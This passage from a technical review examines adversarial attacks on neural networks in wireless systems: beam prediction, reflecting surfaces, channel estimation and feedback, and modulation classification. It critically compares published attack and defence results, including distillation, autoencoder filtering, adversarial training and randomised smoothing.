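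Between −40 and −20 dB PSR, this attack reduced accuracy much more than Gaussian or uniform noise of the same power. At higher ratios, the noise reduced accuracy about as much as the attack. The evidence for an adversarial effect therefore comes from weak perturbations, not the strong ones that Kuzlu and colleagues used for their headline figures.

Since the second-best beam may serve the user almost as well as the best one, Kim and colleagues also designed an attack that aims for a bad beam. It first tries to steer the classifier to the worst beam, then to the second worst, and so on up to a chosen limit of 4, 8 or 12 beams. It worked better when the attacker knew the true order of the beams than when the attacker ranked them by the classifier's scores, because the classifier is trained to find only the best beam. Under strong random noise, the classifier chose one of the worse beams about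 half the time. Kim and colleagues state that data rates drop notably but report only accuracy.

The base station sends its beams in turn, so a jammer could choose a different power for each. But the attacker has to know all 12 strengths to compute the perturbation, and by the time the phone has measured the last beam, it is too late to disturb the first. The gradient-based perturbation also lowers some strengths, whereas interference unrelated to the pilots tends to raise them, because signal strength is a power. Lowering a strength requires cancelling the pilot with a wave in opposite phase.

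Kim and colleagues point out that the attack works even with fluctuations too small for typical hardware to resolve. This would make the attack hard to detect, but the same hardware may also round the fluctuations away before they reach the classifier.

### A filter in front of the beam classifier

*Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* also works from signal strengths, at 28 GHz in a DeepMIMO model of downtown Boston. The phone measures 13 of the base station's 32 wide beams and reports their strengths, and a classifier in the base station picks one of 128 narrow beams. A variational autoencoder in front of the classifier compresses the 13 strengths into eight numbers, each drawn at random from a narrow range that the encoder computes, and then rebuilds the strengths from those numbers.

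The training inputs are clean and perturbed strengths, and the target is always the clean version. A second term in the loss keeps the eight numbers close to a standard normal distribution. The best-performing version retrains the classifier together with the filter.

Without an attack, the classifier found the best beam in 90.3% of cases. Under attack, its accuracy was:

| PSR | No defence | Distillation | Filter | Filter and retrained classifier |
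|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | 79.5% | 88.4% | 85.2% | 90.2% |
| −10 dB | 45.5% | 69.9% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| 0 dB | 4.7% | 45.3% | 72.4% | 85.4% |

The filter clearly beats distillation against strong perturbations. Under 0 dB perturbations from a surrogate model, the distilled classifier's accuracy was 47.8%, almost as low as the 45.3% in the table. An attacker can therefore seriously reduce a distilled classifier's accuracy without access to its gradients, as Carlini and Wagner found with images. Even so, the distilled classifier did far better than the undefended one, whose accuracy under the surrogate attack was 7.2%.

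The paper's results table labels the stronger attacks "white-box", but they are semi-white-box, like those of Sahay and colleagues, and take only a single step. The paper also doesn't compare the attacks with random noise, an omission that matters most at 0 dB.

The decibel figures in this table give the ratio of the perturbation's squared length to that of the vector of strengths. Because the strengths are already powers, this is not an ordinary power ratio. At −20 dB, the perturbation is a tenth as long as the vector of strengths. Interference unrelated to the pilots would need about a tenth of their power to cause such a change, which is −10 dB by the usual definition. The figures therefore can't be compared with those of Kim and colleagues, who use ordinary power ratios.

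The paper reports effective spectral efficiency only without an attack. In those results, searching all 128 beams gives an excellent signal but the lowest effective rate, because the search takes so long. Under attack, the paper reports accuracy and the error in the rebuilt strengths, so we don't know how much the attack lowers the data rate or how much the filter restores.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for data rate because the 128 beams overlap heavily. If a user with one direct path is exactly in line with the best beam and the classifier picks the beam next to it, the antennas' signals arrive with phase errors between −45° and +45°. The user still receives 81% of the power, which reduces the data rate by at most 0.3 bit/s/Hz. The user receives 41% of the power if the chosen beam is two away from the best one, and practically none if it is four away.

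The attack often seems to push the best beam well down the classifier's ranking. Without an attack, the best beam was among the classifier's top three in 98.2% of cases. At −10 dB and without a defence, this fell to 53.6%, so a brief test of the top three beams would recover little of the lost performance.

The filter adds 0.65 ms of computation to the classifier's 2.83 ms. Together they take more than three times as long as measuring the 13 beams (1 ms), although the paper treats prediction time as negligible compared with the sweep. Computation and measurement combined still take less than half as long as a full search.

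Another defence checks how well the training data support a prediction. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) compares the classifier's activations with those of the nearest training examples, layer by layer, and picks the beam that those examples' labels support best. If no beam had much support, a base station could sweep through the beams instead.

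### Reflecting surfaces

When an obstacle blocks a narrow beam, a reflecting surface can redirect the signal around it. The surface is a panel of small passive elements, each of which shifts the phase of the wave it reflects by an adjustable amount. If the reflections from *N* elements arrive in step, their amplitudes add up and the user receives *N*² times the power from one element, compared with about *N* times if the phases are random. A panel of 256 elements with four phase settings each has 4²⁵⁶ possible combinations, far too many to try, so researchers train neural networks to choose the settings.

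Catak, Kuzlu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Hardening of Intelligent Reflecting Surfaces Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, tested such a network and found that distillation made it significantly more robust. According to Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Dual-Use Nature and Security Implications of Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces*, the network learns from DeepMIMO data to predict the achievable rate from a description of the surroundings, and the attacks are again FGSM, BIM, PGD and the momentum method.

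BIM was the most damaging attack on the undefended network, but the momentum method was the most damaging on the distilled one. The momentum method was also the most damaging, by a small margin, on the distilled beam networks of Kuzlu and colleagues in all three scenarios at ε = 0.10. Testing distillation with BIM alone would therefore have somewhat overstated its benefit.

Wang and colleagues attribute the protection to gradient masking, so the doubts about distilled beam predictors apply here too. The measure of damage is again MSE, which does not show whether the surface's settings got worse. A surface can tolerate moderate errors. If its phases are off by random amounts between −45° and +45°, the user still receives about 81% of the power, as with a neighbouring beam.

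The message that carries the settings to the surface is another target. Wang and colleagues describe a system in which the base station compresses the settings with one network and the surface's controller rebuilds them with another. Because the message travels over a radio channel, an attacker can transmit a perturbation on top of it. In simulations, FGSM perturbations caused more errors in the rebuilt settings than noise jamming did under comparable conditions. The simulated attacker knew all the weights of both networks.

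## Channel estimation and channel feedback

A base station that computes a beam for each user, instead of picking one from a fixed list, needs an estimate of the channel from every antenna. Neural networks can help make that estimate and send it from the phone to the base station.

### From pilots to a beam

Least squares estimation divides the received signal by the pilot *x*, which gives the channel *h* plus an error *n*/*x* that contains all the noise *n*. Linear minimum mean square error (LMMSE) estimation filters out much of that noise. For a single coefficient, it multiplies the least squares estimate by *S*/(*S* + *N*), where *S* and *N* are the average powers of signal and noise. For many coefficients, this factor becomes a matrix that also uses the similarity between neighbouring antennas and subcarriers.

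The system that Zhai and colleagues simulate has a base station with 32 antennas and 1,024 subcarriers. Each antenna sends pilots on every 32nd subcarrier, so the phone can tell the antennas apart. The pilots arrive 10 dB above the noise, which would leave an error of about 10% of the channel's power in a raw estimate. LMMSE estimation reduces it to 0.5% (−22.75 dB). The estimate then reaches the base station in five steps:

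1. The phone converts the estimate into angles and delays, a form in which 864 complex numbers describe all 32,768 pairs of antenna and subcarrier.
2. A neural encoder compresses these into 104 values and rounds each to one of four levels, which takes 208 bits.
3. The phone sends the bits with a checksum and repeats them if they arrive damaged.
4. A neural decoder in the base station rebuilds the channel.
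5. The base station computes the beam from the rebuilt channel.

After the fourth step the error is 8% (−10.83 dB), so without an attacker most of it comes from compression.

### How a wrong estimate becomes lost rate

To serve one user, the base station weights its antennas to match the estimated channel. If the estimate differs from the true channel by an angle θ (treating both as vectors with one entry per antenna), the user receives only the fraction cos²θ of the power that a perfect estimate would deliver:

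SE = log₂(1 + SNR · cos²θ)

At an SNR of 10, a perfect estimate gives 3.46 bit/s/Hz. If half the power misses the user, 2.58 remain, a loss of 25%.

The length of the estimated vector does not affect this beam. An estimate twice as large as the true channel and an estimate of zero both have an error of 0 dB, meaning that the error is as strong as the channel itself, but the first gives a perfect beam and the second gives none. In the feedback scheme of *MIMO Broadcast Channels with Finite Rate Feedback*, phones report only the channel's direction.

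With several users, a beam in the wrong direction also causes interference. The base station shapes each user's beam to cancel out at the other users, and errors in its knowledge of their channels spoil the cancellation. Suppose a second user's signal is as strong as the first user's and 1% of its power leaks through. At an SNR of 100, the first user's SINR is 100/(1 + 1) = 50, which reduces the rate by about 1 bit/s/Hz. If the base station raises its power tenfold, the leakage also grows tenfold, and the SINR is 1,000/(10 + 1) = 91 instead of the 1,000 it would be without leakage. The loss is now 3.4 bit/s/Hz, and no amount of power can raise the SINR above 100. Ravindran and Jindal conclude in *MIMO Broadcast Channels with Block Diagonalization and Finite Rate Feedback* that the accuracy of the channel knowledge has to improve in proportion to the SNR.

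Hou, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Undermining Deep Learning Based Channel Estimation via Adversarial Wireless Signal Fabrication* that receivers also need the channel estimate to decode data. If the estimate's phase is wrong by more than 45°, a receiver decodes every QPSK symbol as a neighbouring one, even without noise.

### Attacks on learned estimators

In *Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation*, Catak, Kuzlu and colleagues (2022) attacked a small convolutional network with 6,977 parameters. The network takes a grid of pilot measurements covering 612 subcarriers and 14 symbol periods and estimates the channel across the grid. They generated 256 examples with MATLAB's 5G toolbox for a link with one antenna at each end, varying the echoes, the Doppler shift and the noise.

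They used FGSM, BIM, PGD, the momentum method and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no ε because it looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves a given goal. At ε = 3.0, BIM had a "success ratio" of 0.90, which fell to 0.07 after defensive distillation. The paper describes this ratio as the share of test samples that the attacker makes the network mispredict. But a regression network has no right or wrong labels to count, and the formula computes something else:

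success = average of (error under attack − error without attack) / error under attack

A value of 0.5 therefore means that the attack doubled the squared error, and 0.9 means that it multiplied the error by ten.

The table gives the mean squared error times 1,000. The PSR values are estimates based on the example inputs printed in the paper and on the assumption that the attack changes every real and imaginary part by ε.

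| ε | Approximate PSR | BIM, undefended | BIM, distilled | FGSM, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 28 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| 0.1 | −16.5 dB | 28.5 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 dB | 36.8 | 29.2 | 27.9 |
| 1.0 | +3.5 dB | 73.0 | 29.2 | 28.1 |
| 2.0 | +9.5 dB | 192.0 | 29.2 | 28.9 |
| 3.0 | +13 dB | 306.5 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

The example inputs have magnitudes of about 0.9, so a perturbation with ε = 3.0 has roughly 20 times the power of the signal. The perturbation may have been even stronger, because BIM as printed moves by a full ε at each step and never clips. At ε = 0.1, the only value in the table that keeps the perturbation well below the signal's power, BIM raised the error by just over 1%.

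The network seems to suppress most of the perturbation. At ε = 3.0, the squared change to each input number is 9, but the squared error in the output grows by only 0.28. At every budget, the increase in squared error is between 3 and 5% of the squared input change. A least-squares estimate from pilots of unit strength would pass the whole change into its output. Catak and colleagues conclude that the network is significantly vulnerable, but their figures mainly show that overwhelming interference ruins an estimate. They report no test with random noise.

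The distilled network shows clear signs of gradient masking. Its error under BIM stops growing at ε = 0.5, and at ε = 3.0 single-step FGSM does more damage than BIM. None of the five attacks took the distillation into account, for example by using a surrogate's gradients. As with the distilled beam predictors, it is unclear where the softmax is applied, because the text mentions a softmax layer but the list of layers contains only three convolutions.

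In *Adversarial Training for Jamming-Robust Channel Estimation in OFDM Systems*, Mendonça, Diniz and colleagues (2024) tested a network that refines the least-squares channel estimate on 64 subcarriers. They applied FGSM directly to the network's input and simulated a jammer that transmits over the pilots, guided by two eavesdropping devices that measure a similar channel. At ε = 0.01, the direct attack did the most damage to the undefended network, while the jammer did about as much as random noise. Both attacks harmed the plain least-squares estimate too, so Mendonça and colleagues suspected the perturbation was too strong.

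They therefore redesigned the attack to raise the network's error while leaving the least-squares estimate almost intact. The least-squares estimator plays the role of the human viewer in image attacks, who should not notice the change. The new attack subtracts a fifth of the least-squares error from the loss and reduces ε by 20% for every 5 dB of SNR. Random noise now did more harm than the direct attack. But the noise has variance ε, whereas FGSM changes each number by ε and so has a power of only ε² per number. At ε = 0.01, the noise is at least 50 times stronger, so the greater harm it did is weak evidence of whether the network is fragile. Adversarial training improved the estimates under attack without making them worse on clean pilots.

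Other attacks need no knowledge of the current signal. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that estimates the channel and detects the transmitted bits in one pass. They trained a generator to turn random numbers into perturbations and rotated each one by a random phase, because a real attacker would not be synchronised with the transmitter. At −10 and −20 dB PSR, the generator caused slightly more bit errors than a single universal perturbation. Its main advantage is that its output keeps changing, whereas a receiver can measure a fixed perturbation by subtracting the known pilots from the received signal, and then cancel it. Perturbations computed on a substitute network were only slightly less effective than those computed on the target network.

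### Perturbing the report on its way to the base station

In *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020) attacked the radio link between CsiNet's encoder and decoder. CsiNet compresses 2,048 real numbers describing the channel into a codeword of 512 or fewer. The phone sends the codeword as analogue values rather than bits, a form of joint source-channel coding.

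The attacker adds one fixed perturbation to every codeword. Liu and colleagues computed it by inserting a layer between the trained encoder and decoder. This layer only adds a vector, which they trained to maximise the reconstruction error. They assumed that the attacker knows the channel to the base station and can compensate for it.

The direction of the perturbation clearly matters in this experiment. At −30 dB PSR, a thousandth of the codeword's power, the perturbation raised the error by 8.94 dB (a factor of about 8) in a network trained with noise at 10 dB SNR, and by 14.03 dB (a factor of about 25) in one trained at 20 dB. Gaussian noise of equal power became almost harmless to the same networks as the power fell. Networks that compress more strongly were slightly more resistant, which Liu and colleagues attribute to their relying less on the codeword and more on learned parameters.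 Stronger compression also leaves a larger initial error, so the same added error is a smaller increase in decibels. Liu and colleagues did not measure the effect on data rates.

Digital feedback largely protects the link between encoder and decoder from attack. A perturbation strong enough to change the bits makes the checksum fail, so the phone sends them again. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, who found attacks on this link ineffective under the conditions they considered.

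### Perturbing the pilots before the report exists

Zhai and colleagues found a way to attack the encoder's input by radio, which Liu and colleagues had dismissed as hardly possible. Their attacker transmits while the base station is sending pilots, so the phone estimates the channel incorrectly, compresses the wrong estimate and delivers it without bit errors. The checksum can't reveal the attack because it detects only errors that occur while the report is being sent.

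LMMSE estimation is linear, so an attacker's interference shifts the estimate by an amount that does not depend on the true channel. The attacker can therefore prepare a waveform in advance. Zhai and colleagues trained a generator to produce such waveforms and separately optimised a single universal waveform with PGD. For both methods, they computed gradients through the estimator, encoder, rounding and decoder. The estimator is conventional, and only the feedback network, a Transformer encoder and decoder, is learned.

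The attacker knows the weights of both networks, the pilots and the estimator's settings, but not the current channel between the base station and the phone. It knows only the statistics of its own channel to the phone, including the direction of the direct path. It has 32 antennas, accurate synchronisation and a link to the phone that is on average as strong as the base station's. Its row of antennas would be about 2.3 m long at the simulated frequency of 2 GHz.

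The next table compares signals with the same transmitted energy, 4 dB below that of the pilots, when the direct path from the attacker is ten times as strong as all reflections combined. The "power kept" column gives the average of cos²θ.

| Attacker's signal | Error of phone's estimate | Error at base station | Power kept | Rate (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.75 dB | −10.83 dB | 0.921 | 3.290 |
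| Gaussian noise | −16.30 dB | −10.31 dB | 0.911 | 3.277 |
| Copy of the pilots | −21.52 dB | −10.79 dB | 0.920 | 3.289 |
| Noise beamed at the phone | −2.73 dB | −4.45 dB | 0.728 | 2.988 |
| Waveform computed against the estimator | 5.63 dB | −1.82 dB | 0.570 | 2.662 |
| Universal waveform (PGD) | 2.89 dB | 0.62 dB | 0.480 | 2.421 |
| Generator | 2.80 dB | 0.84 dB | 0.485 | 2.429 |

The generator cut the rate by 26%, while ordinary Gaussian noise cut it by less than 1%. Much of that gap comes from aiming, since 32 antennas can concentrate their energy on the phone and the ordinary noise is not aimed. Beamed noise is the fairer control because its energy at the phone is within 0.1 dB of the generator's, and it reduces the rate by 9%. The rest of the generator's effect comes from the shape of its waveform.

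The waveform computed against the estimator produced a much larger error in the phone's estimate than the universal waveform did, but a smaller error at the base station. This is evidence that the learned network matters. The most harmful signal is thus the one that best survives compression and reconstruction, even if another signal distorts the measurement more.

But the network does not amplify the attack. Under the generator, the error falls from 2.80 dB in the phone's own estimate to 0.84 dB at the base station. A conventional report that accurately reproduced the phone's estimate would have had the larger error. Zhai and colleagues did not test a conventional feedback method, so it is unclear how much of the lost rate a network without learned components would have avoided. They also simulated only one user, so the 26% does not include interference from misdirected beams.

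The attack depends heavily on the direct path. When the attacker's signal reached the phone only by reflection, the rate was 3.223 bit/s/Hz, a loss of 2%. An attacker who knew the exact channel to the phone at that moment could still reduce the rate to 2.320, but would have to learn the channel without the phone's help. Less precise statistics hindered the attack less than the loss of the direct path did. In the strong-path scenario, with the attack signal 2 dB below the pilots, a generator trained for a weaker direct path reduced the rate to 2.078, compared with 2.006 for one trained for that scenario.

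### Retraining the feedback network

Zhai and colleagues used alternating training as a defence. At the settings in the table, it reduced the error that a newly optimised generator caused at the base station from 0.84 dB to −2.31 dB, or by about half. The rate rose only from 2.429 to 2.586 bit/s/Hz, recovering less than a fifth of the rate lost to the attack. They also trained a separate network for each combination of attacker channel and power, but a real phone would not know which attack to expect.

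In a further comparison with equal amounts of training, adding Gaussian noise to the pilots hardly helped. The error under attack was 2.32 dB, compared with 2.46 dB for training on clean pilots alone. Training against a fixed generator lowered it to 1.15 dB and alternating training to −2.25 dB, while raising the error without an attack from 6% to 9%.

These networks were trained on a mixture of clean and attacked pilots. When the attacker's energy equalled that of the pilots, training on attacked pilots alone lowered the squared error of the rebuilt channel under attack from 1.31 to −0.72 dB. The rate still fell from 2.266 to 1.871 bit/s/Hz, because the rebuilt channel was further from the true one in direction.

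## Signal classifiers attacked over the air

A signal classifier has no known pilots to use as a reference, unlike a phone that measures its channel. Spectrum monitors use classifiers to trace interference, devices that share a band use them to identify other transmitters, and military receivers use them to gather information about an opponent's radios.

Most of the attack research concerns modulation classification, which means identifying how a transmitter puts information onto a wave. QPSK varies only the phase, 16-QAM varies phase and amplitude, and FM radio varies the frequency. Engineers used to design measurements by hand for each family of signals, but a neural network learns the differences from raw samples.

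Researchers have mostly attacked the same classifier, VT-CNN2, on the same public dataset, RML2016.10a. The dataset contains 220,000 simulated recordings of 128 complex samples each, covering eight digital and three analogue modulations at signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) from −20 to 18 dB. VT-CNN2 has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. It makes many mistakes even without an attacker. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, Bahramali and colleagues measured an accuracy of 69% at an SNR of 10 dB, compared with 9% for random guessing.

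### The first attacks

Sadeghi and Larsson attacked VT-CNN2 in 2018, in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*. For each possible label, they computed the gradient direction that makes the label more likely, then searched along it for the shortest step that changes the classifier's output. They used the shortest of these steps as the perturbation. At all three SNRs they tested, the classifier misclassified every signal once the perturbation was as strong as the noise. At an SNR of 10 dB, this is a PSR of −10 dB.

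The search matters because plain FGSM always takes a step of fixed size away from the true label, so it can miss a nearby wrong label in another direction. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) ran plain FGSM against the same classifier at what they treat as the same setting, and the classifier was still correct about 40% of the time.

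Sadeghi and Larsson also computed a universal perturbation from 50 signals, which took 0.3 seconds. At −10 dB PSR, it cut the accuracy by half. They found ordinary jamming with Gaussian noise of equal power much less effective, but don't state how many decibels of power the attacker saves. If the signal is 10 dB above the noise, jamming at −10 dB PSR only doubles the noise and lowers the SNR from 10 to 7 dB. A classifier trained on signals with SNRs as low as −20 dB should handle that easily.

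Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation worked almost as well when they computed it on a substitute network of a different design, or shifted it in time by a random amount. They concluded that an attacker doesn't need the model or exact timing. But they added the perturbation directly to the received samples, without modeling the channel between the attacker and the receiver.

### What the radio path does to a perturbation

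Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, put the attacker's channel into the simulation. For each of the 128 samples, the receiver gets

*r*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + *g*ⱼδⱼ + *n*ⱼ

This is the usual sum of the signal *x*, the perturbation δ and the noise *n*, with *g* as the attacker's channel. The attacker's budget limits the total energy of δ as it leaves the attacker's antenna. Sadeghi and Larsson's experiment corresponds to setting every *g*ⱼ to 1.

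Suppose that the classifier is linear for small changes and that perturbing any one of the input's 128 samples in exactly the right direction raises the loss by one unit. A perturbation that arrives unchanged then raises the loss by 128 units. If the channel rotates a sample's perturbation by an angle θ, that sample contributes only cos θ units. If the angle is random and different for every sample, the contributions mostly cancel and the total is typically about 8 units, as likely negative as positive, which is no better than random noise of the same power.

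Kim and colleagues simulated the attacker's channel with Rayleigh fading (a standard model for a signal that arrives by many reflections), shadowing, and loss over distance. At low power, a perturbation computed without accounting for this channel hardly affected the classifier.

This model makes the attack harder by giving each sample its own fading coefficient. At a million samples per second, 128 samples last about an eighth of a millisecond, and the channel hardly changes in that time unless something moves very fast. If the echoes are also short, all the *g*ⱼ are nearly equal, and the attacker is missing only one gain and one phase. The whole perturbation then arrives rotated by a single angle. In the linear example, the perturbation keeps its full effect at 0°, loses all of it at 90° and helps the classifier at 180°.

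Bahramali and colleagues simulated this milder case, with one random rotation for each perturbation, and their attack still worked. Against a linear model it would not work on average, because every rotation that helps the attacker has an opposite that hurts the attack. But a classifier with 11 labels isn't linear, and if a signal lies between two wrong labels, a push in either direction can cause an error.

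### What knowledge of the channel restores

An attacker who knows *g* can compensate for the rotation in advance, so the contributions add up again. Compensating for the channel's effect on amplitude, however, can weaken the attack. Suppose two samples are equally useful to the attacker, but the channel passes one at full amplitude and the other at a tenth. To make both arrive equally strong, the attacker has to put 99% of the energy into the weak one. With one unit of energy in total, each then arrives with an amplitude of about 0.1, for a total effect of 0.2. If the attacker instead puts nearly all the energy into the strong sample, the total effect is about 1.

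Kim and colleagues compared these two approaches and a compromise between them. Inverting the channel did clearly worse than weighting each sample by the strength of its path. At most power levels, the best attack used this weighting and moved away from the true label in several steps, rather than toward a chosen wrong label. They published the results as curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

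It is also unclear how powerful a transmitter the attack would need. The paper states the perturbation's power relative to the noise, but not whether this is before or after loss over distance. With the published settings, that loss alone reduces the perturbation's amplitude to 1/500 of its original value, a drop of 54 dB.

Knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the signal. A universal perturbation built from 40 earlier recordings, with exact channel knowledge, outperformed perturbations tailored to the current signal by an attacker who knew only the channel's statistics. At high power, it also outperformed the tailored attack that inverts the channel.

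An attacker can estimate the channel to a phone by listening to the phone's own transmissions on the same frequency, because the channel is the same in both directions. This method does not work against a classifier whose receiver only monitors the spectrum, because that receiver never transmits. The attacker may know the channel's statistics but has no obvious way to learn its phase at a given moment. Results that assume exact channel knowledge are therefore a worst case, much like those that assume full knowledge of a model's weights.

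The attack also transferred less easily than in Sadeghi and Larsson's experiment. When the substitute network had the same design as the target but different training data, the universal perturbation did about as well as other attacks with limited channel knowledge. When the substitute had one extra hidden layer, the universal perturbation did no better at high power than a perturbation that ignored the channel.

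### One waveform for several receivers

A transmission reaches every receiver in range, but through a different channel for each. Kim and colleagues found that a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second.

To fool both receivers with a single waveform, they computed the best direction for each receiver through its own channel. The joint version added the two weighted gradients before searching for a common wrong label, while the separate version completed two perturbations and then added them. The joint version did better at every power level. Equal weights worked best when the two channels had the same statistics. When one channel was stronger on average, it was better to give the weaker one twice the weight.

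A rough calculation shows how much power an attacker loses by using one waveform against several receivers. In a space of 128 complex numbers, the best directions for two unrelated channels are nearly at right angles. If the waveform is halfway between them, only half its power is effective at each receiver, a loss of 3 dB. With ten receivers, the share falls to a tenth, a loss of 10 dB. Kim and colleagues mention authentication systems with several sensors in different places as a possible target. This loss suggests a reason to use several sensors, especially if the system compares their outputs and the attacker doesn't know all the channels.

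### Late, early and interrupted perturbations

Zhang and colleagues at the University of Arizona studied timing, using a simple channel with noise but no fading. Besides VT-CNN2, they attacked classifiers that identify a signal as Wi-Fi, LTE or 5G, which help networks share a band. Each input has 512 complex samples, and the waveforms come from simulation software. Recurrent networks, which process the samples in order, reached about 91% accuracy, and a convolutional network reached 97%. These figures may be too high, because consecutive inputs overlap in all but one sample, so a test input could nearly duplicate a training input.

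The more accurate convolutional network was also easier to fool with stronger perturbations. The table shows the recurrent network's accuracy under FGSM and under DeepFool, an iterative attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label.

| What the attacker knows | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| The design, but not the weights | 19.7% | 38.4% |
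| Number and type of layers, but not their sizes | 34.8% | 61.9% |
| Only that the network is recurrent | 35.6% | 58.0% |
| Nothing (uses a convolutional network) | 48.4% | 77.0% |

Guessing among three signal types would give 33% accuracy, so a fully informed attacker pushes the classifier below chance. The PSR was between −12 and −10 dB except for the last DeepFool entry, where it was −20 dB. DeepFool goes from the stronger attack to the weaker one when the attacker lacks full knowledge. It stops just past the decision boundary, which may lie a little further away in a slightly different network.

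All these perturbations arrive exactly synchronized with the signal. When Zhang and colleagues delayed an FGSM perturbation by a single sample, it lost much of its effect on the Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G classifier. The effect kept shrinking as the delay grew to about 100 samples, but remained greater than that of equally strong noise. On VT-CNN2, a weak perturbation (about −16 dB PSR) was no more effective than noise once the delay exceeded ten samples.

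At 20 million samples per second, the usual rate for a 20 MHz channel, each sample lasts 50 nanoseconds, and a radio wave travels 15 m in that time. So an attacker would have to know the distances to both the transmitter and the receiver to within a few metres.

An attacker also can't finish a tailored perturbation until all 512 samples have arrived, which is too late to disturb them. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried adding perturbations computed for earlier inputs. On the Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G data, the effect levelled off at a lag of about 50 inputs and stayed above that of noise. Since the inputs start one sample apart, this lag is only about 50 samples, whereas a real attacker would lag by at least 512. Some of the effect would probably survive at that lag, because it had stopped shrinking, but they didn't test lags that long.

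These findings don't contradict those of Sadeghi and Larsson, whose universal perturbation lost little effectiveness when shifted. A universal perturbation doesn't have to match the details of one signal. VT-CNN2 is also convolutional, and a convolutional layer responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it occurs.

An attacker could also listen for part of the time and transmit for the rest, which would make the attack harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by leaving out part of each perturbation. The attack remained effective with 50 of the 512 samples missing, and still did more harm than noise with 300 missing. So the errors don't depend on a few decisive samples, which fits the explanation that many small contributions add up.

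### Perturbations that keep changing

Bahramali and colleagues' generator keeps changing its perturbation so that a receiver can't measure and subtract it. In modulation classification, a receiver that estimated a single universal perturbation from 10,000 pilots and subtracted it reached 67% accuracy, close to the 69% without an attack. Against the generator, accuracy was 23% with the same kind of defence.

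The defence itself caused part of this damage, since Bahramali and colleagues found that the attack did more harm with the defence than without it. In that test, the receiver had the structure of the attacker's generator but not its weights. It therefore trained its own generator and subtracted the output. This output differed from what the attacker had sent, so subtracting it added a second adversarial perturbation to the first. Without a defence, the attacker's generator was not much better than a single universal perturbation.

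Subtracting the perturbation is an odd defence for a modulation classifier because it requires a transmitter that sends known pilots, and a receiver that knows the pilots usually knows the modulation too. For a spectrum monitor listening to unknown transmitters, even a fixed perturbation would be much harder to isolate.

### Randomised smoothing

Some defences have a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the receiver makes several copies of a signal, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If the vote is too close, the receiver gives no answer. Designers normally train the classifier on noisy copies as well.

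A small perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly and can change only a few of the votes. Suppose the winning label would receive a share *p* of the votes if the receiver made infinitely many copies. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It is 0 if *p* is 50% and about 1.28 if *p* is 90%, so a clearer majority gives a larger radius. More noise also gives a larger radius, but makes the signal harder to classify.

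Kim and colleagues applied this to modulation classification with 20 copies and σ = 0.001. In one example, the attacker made a 64-QAM signal look like 16-QAM. The classifier labeled 14 copies as 64-QAM and six as 16-QAM. Twenty fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 11.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed at 95% confidence, so the classifier gave no answer. In another example, it labeled all 20 copies correctly.

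They give no radius, but it can be estimated from the formula. A unanimous vote of 20 copies shows with 95% confidence only that *p* is at least 86%, which makes *R* about 0.0011. A recording in this dataset has a length of about 0.1, judging by the signal amplitudes in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The guarantee therefore covers perturbations only up to about −39 dB PSR, and beyond that even a unanimous vote can be wrong. A perturbation at −20 dB has about 80 times as much power as one at that limit, and one at −10 dB about 800 times. More copies would help only a little, since even a true *p* of 99.9% gives a limit of about −30 dB.

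Adding more noise doesn't solve this. Kim and colleagues found that large values of σ reduced accuracy, and at σ = 0.01 the added noise has about two and a half times the signal's power. Using small values during training improved accuracy at every attack strength. They attribute part of this improvement to the extra training data, because the network has more parameters than there are training examples.

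Bahramali and colleagues tested smoothing against their generator. These are their results with 20 copies:

| σ | Signals that got an answer | Correct among those answered | Correct among all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 49.8% | 90.0% | 45% |
| 0.001 | 47.1% | 81.9% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 53.2% | 16.0% | 9% |

The last column is the product of the other two. With little noise, the classifier's answers are reliable, but it abstains on half the signals. Bahramali and colleagues call this impractical, and it would be for a link that has to decode every block. It may be acceptable for a spectrum monitor that can wait for another recording. The researchers don't report how often the classifier abstained without an attack, so some of the unanswered signals may have been difficult to classify anyway.

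The first row is also puzzling because noise with σ = 0.0001 is about 36 dB below the signal, so the 20 copies are almost identical and should nearly always agree. Either the perturbed signals lay extremely close to the border between two labels, or the test used a different scale for the signals or the noise.

### Defences against attacks absent from training

A classifier trained on one kind of perturbation may fail on another. In the Arizona experiments, adversarial training with a strong FGSM perturbation helped against attacks of similar strength, but could make the classifier worse against much weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier for each of several strengths, and put another network in front to estimate the strength of the attack. The estimator was right 72% of the time and usually close when it was wrong.

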